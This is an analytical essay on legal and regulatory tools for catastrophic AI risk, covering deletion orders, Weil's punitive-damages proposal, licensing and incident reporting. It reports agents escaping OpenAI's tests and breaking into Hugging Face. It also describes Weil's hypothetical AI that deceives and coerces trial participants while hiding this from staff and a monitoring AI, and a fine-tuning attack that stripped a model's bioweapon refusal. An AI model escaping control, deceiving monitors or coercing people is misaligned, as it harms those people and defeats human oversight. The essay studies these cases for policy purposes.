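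| Don't deceive consumers | Only where consumers rely on what the company says | Not to a model that stays inside the company, unless the company misdescribes it in public | It corrects the statement and may leave the model as it was | Refunds cover ordinary losses |
| Act only on shown injury | No; the first serious failure could be the worst | Yes, which is the problem | It comes too late | Not for the largest harms |
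| An AI's autonomy excuses nobody | Yes | Yes, in places that have adopted the rule | Yes, as part of another claim | Only up to what the company and its insurers can pay |

### Where the early norms stop working

A deletion order like Everalbum's, which gave the company 90 days to delete its models, could not reach every copy of a publicly released model. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) note in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Llama 2, a leading model that Meta had released for anyone to download, was a file of about 140 gigabytes. An ordinary home connection could download it in a little over an hour, and people who run such a model on their own computers leave almost no trace.

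Safeguards don't hold up very well after a model's release. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at MIT asked a Meta model for help in obtaining the 1918 influenza virus, and it refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training the original. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but the experiment suggests that developers have little control over a model once its weights are public.

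Deletion could still work on a dangerous model that had never left the company, at least until the company trained another. But regulators would have to act much faster than the FTC did over OkCupid. The legal basis for ordering deletion is also uncertain, since a developer could build a dangerous model entirely from lawful text. The best precedent for such a case is the Rite Aid order, which concerned the misuse of a system.

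Duties based on deception have a different gap. A company that tells consumers nothing about a model can't mislead them about it, so these duties may not cover incidents in internal tests, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents. Product-liability law has a similar limit. It covers commercial sellers, so it would not reach a company that built a system and used it only for its own purposes, as Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

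California's deception claim against OpenAI and the published safety frameworks that SB 53 requires both avoid part of the problem. The FTC's power over unfair practices goes further than its power over deceptive ones because it doesn't depend on a statement. If an escaped agent stole customers' data, the FTC could treat those customers as injured consumers, but it would have to show that they were injured or were likely to be.

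A standard that requires harm to be "likely" is poorly suited to rare disasters. A test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, even though the damage is unlikely. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, the FTC argued that a small chance of a large injury could be enough. The appeals court doubted this when it put the order on hold later that year, and its final ruling in 2018 did not settle the question. If the court's doubts are right, the FTC could not use this power against a practice with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster until disaster became much more likely.

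The rule that a company can't blame its AI is more likely to carry over. The Air Canada ruling and section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code both rest on it. The rule depends on who built or used the system, so greater capability is no reason to abandon it. Companies will probably be more tempted by the excuse as their systems do more without instructions. But the rule only removes a defence, and hardly any developer could pay for $1 trillion of damage even if it accepted all the blame.

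### Weil's price for a near miss

Weil has proposed a way to charge companies for a catastrophe before it happens. He told AXRP that liability insurance coverage tends to max out at around $10 billion. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when weighing a rule's benefits, so a $10 billion policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, liability stops deterring further harm, as Shavell had shown forty years earlier and Weil argued again in Noema.

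Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts add punitive damages, on top of the victim's compensation, when an incident caused harm that the defendant can pay for but could easily have caused much more. The amount would be the size of the possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability. If an incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an uninsurable $1 trillion loss, the damages would include $100 million for that risk.

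His own example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it uses deception and coercion, and hides this from the staff and from another AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, damages rise by $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant. On this view, the company was lucky that the system exposed its deceptiveness in something as modest as a drug trial.

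In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's share of the money:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is all the ordinary harm the company should expect to pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of EP across all injuries. Suppose N is $100 million and the victim suffered $1 million of the $10 million in ordinary harm. Her share of N is $10 million. If precautions against her injury would have done only half as much as average to prevent a catastrophe, her share falls to $5 million.

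The formula is supposed to stop companies from fixing only the small accidents. A company that halved its ordinary harm from $10 million to $5 million, while leaving the catastrophic risk alone, would save $5 million in compensation but still face the full $100 million. The formula fails if the company eliminates small accidents, because then there is no injured person to bring a suit. A reader raised a similar worry about *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, and Weil agreed that it was a potential problem. It looks serious, because companies will try hardest to avoid accidents that cost them $100 million, whether or not avoiding them makes a catastrophe less likely.

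### Odds, punitive damages and causation

Someone has to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. If one expert says 1 in a million and another says 1 in 100, the damages for the same incident could be $1 million or $10 billion. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. He also told AXRP that individual juries can get the figure wrong as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low. Organisations that test models could help by estimating whether a system was capable of a particular kind of catastrophe and how likely it was to cause one. They would have to judge this by what the developer knew, or should have known, when it acted.

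These replies are only partly convincing. A regulator needs a rough idea of the risk, but it can forbid internet access during dangerous tests without deciding whether the risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 100. Juries' errors may average out over hundreds of verdicts, but Weil says his scheme could work with very few cases, or even none if companies expected to lose in court.

The law on punitive damages is a bigger obstacle. Claimants generally have to prove malice or recklessness, which would be hard in most AI accidents. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the clinical-trial example is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. That rule would exclude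 nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might have killed.

Weil points out that some precedents allow high multiples. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. The leading opinion considered the harm that TXO's scheme could have done if it had succeeded, so Weil's summary goes a little too far in saying there is no precedent for counting harm that never occurred. But TXO had acted in bad faith, which a careless AI developer would deny having done.

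Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes by themselves. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that damages should rise when wrongdoers often escape liability, and Weil concedes that courts haven't followed their advice either. He would prefer legislatures to act, since they could drop the requirement of malice and tell companies in advance what they would have to pay. Judges can announce a rule only when a suitable case reaches them. A statute couldn't override the Supreme Court's limits, though Weil thinks clear warning would answer some of the Court's concerns about fairness.

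Weil concedes most on causation. He thinks a court might plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of its freely released model to build a biological weapon. But no court would trace a disaster back to Meta if Chinese developers learned from its model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's rushed system then caused the disaster. He accepts that the government may have to regulate open models directly for this reason. For harms that victims can trace to a developer, he wants strict liability, so that they don't have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Identifying one would often be impossible when nobody knows how to make the system safe.

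He also accepts that the scheme would do little if advanced AI went from harmless to catastrophic without first causing accidents whose damages a developer could pay. Partly to guard against this, he would require developers to buy liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer who thought the risk was imaginary would still have to persuade an insurer to cover it. Harvard College's (2026) notice for a talk he gave that February listed the insurance requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

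The Hugging Face break-in is an awkward test of Weil's proposal. It was roughly the sort of near miss he has in mind, but no injured organisation appears to have sued for damages, and LASST can't win any. A possible award of $100 million might have persuaded Hugging Face to sue. It would also have given OpenAI a strong reason to settle, but a settlement would undermine Weil's scheme less than it would undermine an effort to set precedent, because the company would still pay something for the risk.

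### Approval before anything goes wrong

Arbel and colleagues think that lawsuits and penalties after an incident can't be the main way to control AI. Courts have too many cases and too little money, AI harms are often hard to trace to one company, and the penalties may be too small to deter anyone. They want the government to regulate AI as a technology, from design through training and testing to release. A developer might need a licence before building a new system or putting one to a new use, and would have to justify the plan on grounds such as safety, accuracy and readiness for a disaster.

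They argue against regulating one use at a time because a general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and people will add others after its release. Some dangers will also surprise everyone. A regulator that examines the system itself might catch a danger that no rule mentions, whereas a law on hiring software or deepfakes covers only what legislators thought of.

Arbel and colleagues give the example of an accident at OpenAI that injured nobody. Researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a coding error reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever people rated lowest. Because the instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model was soon writing nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat this as a major accident. But it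 could never have become a test case, and Weil's punitive damages would not have applied either, because there was no victim to compensate.

Arbel and colleagues defend caution with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They argue that when nobody can assign reliable odds, avoiding extinction may be worth giving up even very large benefits. Followed strictly, maximin seems to support banning any research that might lead to extinction. They reject a ban and say they are asking only whether more regulation than the current minimum would be justified. That is a reasonable question, but maximin doesn't determine how much more regulation would be justified.

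Weil's main objection to this kind of regulation is that no agency knows what to require, because nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable system safe. An approved list of precautions also gives a company no reason to look for better ones, whereas the prospect of paying for the risk does. Arbel and colleagues would answer that companies racing each other have so far put very little into safety research.

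The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Weil can accept a licensing system in which the regulator decides how much insurance a developer needs instead of only granting or refusing a licence. Arbel and colleagues value lawsuits as an early warning, because an injured person can go to court long before a legislature takes an interest. Approval in advance has a clear advantage for harms that nobody could pay for, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. But the regulator has to recognise a dangerous system before it has done anything dangerous, and Weil's doubts about whether agencies know enough to do that are hard to dismiss.

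Arbel and colleagues argue that rules against today's harms make it easier to pass rules against catastrophes, since lawmakers can amend an existing law more easily than they can write a new one. If they are right, an agency with trained staff and legal powers may be more useful later than any norm it has set so far. But lawmakers can also roll back an existing law, as they did with Colorado's AI Act.

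### Whether small incidents prompt wider action

Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a smaller disaster to change governments' minds, because legislatures rarely act on warnings about a hypothetical future and a visible failure gives politicians something to respond to. Others expect companies to patch the fault and the public to forget it. An incident that did little damage is easy to describe as a bug, and people who already doubt the danger can take the lack of damage as further evidence that they were right. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA, which she called the normalisation of deviance. In the years before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers repeatedly saw damage to the seals on shuttle booster rockets, and they came to accept it because each flight returned safely.

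The agent incidents of 2026 offer some support to both sides. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of taking a compromised system offline, which looks like fixing the immediate problem and then forgetting it. Courts, senators and EU officials have continued to follow the attack that came next, but their attention has not yet produced a binding rule about how to test a dangerous model.

The history of other technologies suggests that the harm an incident causes is a poor guide to its effect on policy. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of incidents outside AI, reports that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did too little harm to measure. It still reinforced safety regulation that was already getting stricter. The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions, but the hypothesis that the virus came from a laboratory has prompted only some attempts to restrict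 risky virus research and no significant change in policy.

An incident can also turn people against an unrelated technology. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but after it reached people in the mid-1990s, opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries. Supermarkets removed the products, and national bans led to something close to an EU moratorium. An AI incident could similarly produce a strong reaction against something that did not cause it.

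It seems to help to have a plan ready. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on two treaties on nuclear accidents within months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to draft them. When the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in 1985, scientists had been warning for a decade that chemicals called CFCs could destroy ozone, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. The treaty that phased out CFCs followed in 1987. Incidents that led to no action are less likely to appear in a catalogue like this one, so it can't show how often warnings go unheeded.

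### Medical research and oil tankers

In medical research, scandals eventually produced a general norm. In 1964 the public learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. AI Impacts, relying on the historian Laura Stark's work, reports that hearings and lawsuits followed and more research hospitals set up committees to review studies. There was still no national law. In 1971 news broke that researchers had deliberately infected children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with mental disabilities. A year later, a reporter revealed that doctors in the Tuskegee study in Alabama had left hundreds of Black men's syphilis untreated for decades.

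Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. It led to the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles, and to review boards at institutions that receive federal money for research on people. A board has to approve a study before it begins, whether the study is about hepatitis, syphilis or anything else, so the same system could later review studies of gene therapy, which barely existed in 1974.

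Oil shipping is a counterexample. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers and barred some ships from the bay where the spill had happened. The Act also included broader measures, such as a requirement to plan for spills, but its best-known safety measure closely fitted the accident that had prompted it. In 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The damaged well released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*, and double hulls on tankers could not have prevented or limited the spill.

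The 1990 Act did apply to offshore wells, but it generally capped an operator's liability for damages, excluding cleanup costs, at $75 million. BP agreed not to rely on the cap, and the disaster eventually cost it more than $60 billion. Few companies could have paid that much, so the public was fortunate that the company responsible could.

The medical scandals probably led to a general norm because they shared a fault that was easy to state: nobody independent had asked whether the patients had agreed or whether the study was justified. Even so, the norm took three scandals over eight years to emerge. The *Exxon Valdez* had an obvious mechanical weakness that engineers already knew how to fix. The Hugging Face break-in could lead to a general norm or a narrow fix. A rule that closed the route the agents used to reach the internet would be a narrow fix, like the double hull. Requiring independent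 approval for dangerous tests, as review boards do for medical studies, would be more likely to suit a system that escaped by some other route.

The medical example is harder to copy with AI because developers mostly pay for their own research. The US government paid for much of the medical research, so it could attach conditions to the money.

### What incident reports could add

Courts hear only about incidents in which somebody sues. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine industries collect reports of the rest. They use "near miss" more strictly than Weil does, to mean an event that could have caused harm but didn't. They cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. In a study of one hospital, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did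 major harm.

A regulator with reports like these could see patterns that no single lawsuit would reveal. Suppose five developers reported 60 escapes from testing in a year, 40 of them through the same kind of software gateway. Perhaps one would reach a court, but the regulator would know which precaution to ask for. If it wanted a test case, it could choose a typical escape instead of the most notorious one. At present, the public knows how often OpenAI lost control of its agents mainly because California sued.

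The best-known model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in the US in the 1970s. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines and removes the names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports. The railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim think it may be just as hard to win over AI developers, which compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

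Governments can make reporting compulsory instead. According to a 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used this exemption to stay silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed the loophole.

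Weil's scheme conflicts with reporting incidents for the sake of learning, because an engineer who describes how close an incident came to disaster could be giving a claimant the evidence for a $100 million award. Wei and Heim note a consensus that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, and suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability. Companies could then report harmless near misses to a confidential body, while incidents that hurt someone could still lead to lawsuits. The drawback is that a regulator could not bring test cases from the confidential reports, though it could publish the patterns in them and base rules on those patterns. Confidential reporting would also address Arbel and colleagues' concern that court papers can reveal technical details that make dangerous systems easier to build.

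Mandatory reporting has so far depended mostly on confirmed harm, so it has the same weakness as a norm that requires proof of injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI still disclosed the July incident to the EU's AI Office, while recent assessments suggest that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Gomez and colleagues found a better approach in public health. World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, and Gomez and colleagues propose treating the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its model the same way. A company would then have to report an escaped agent even if nobody could prove an injury or agree on the odds of a catastrophe.
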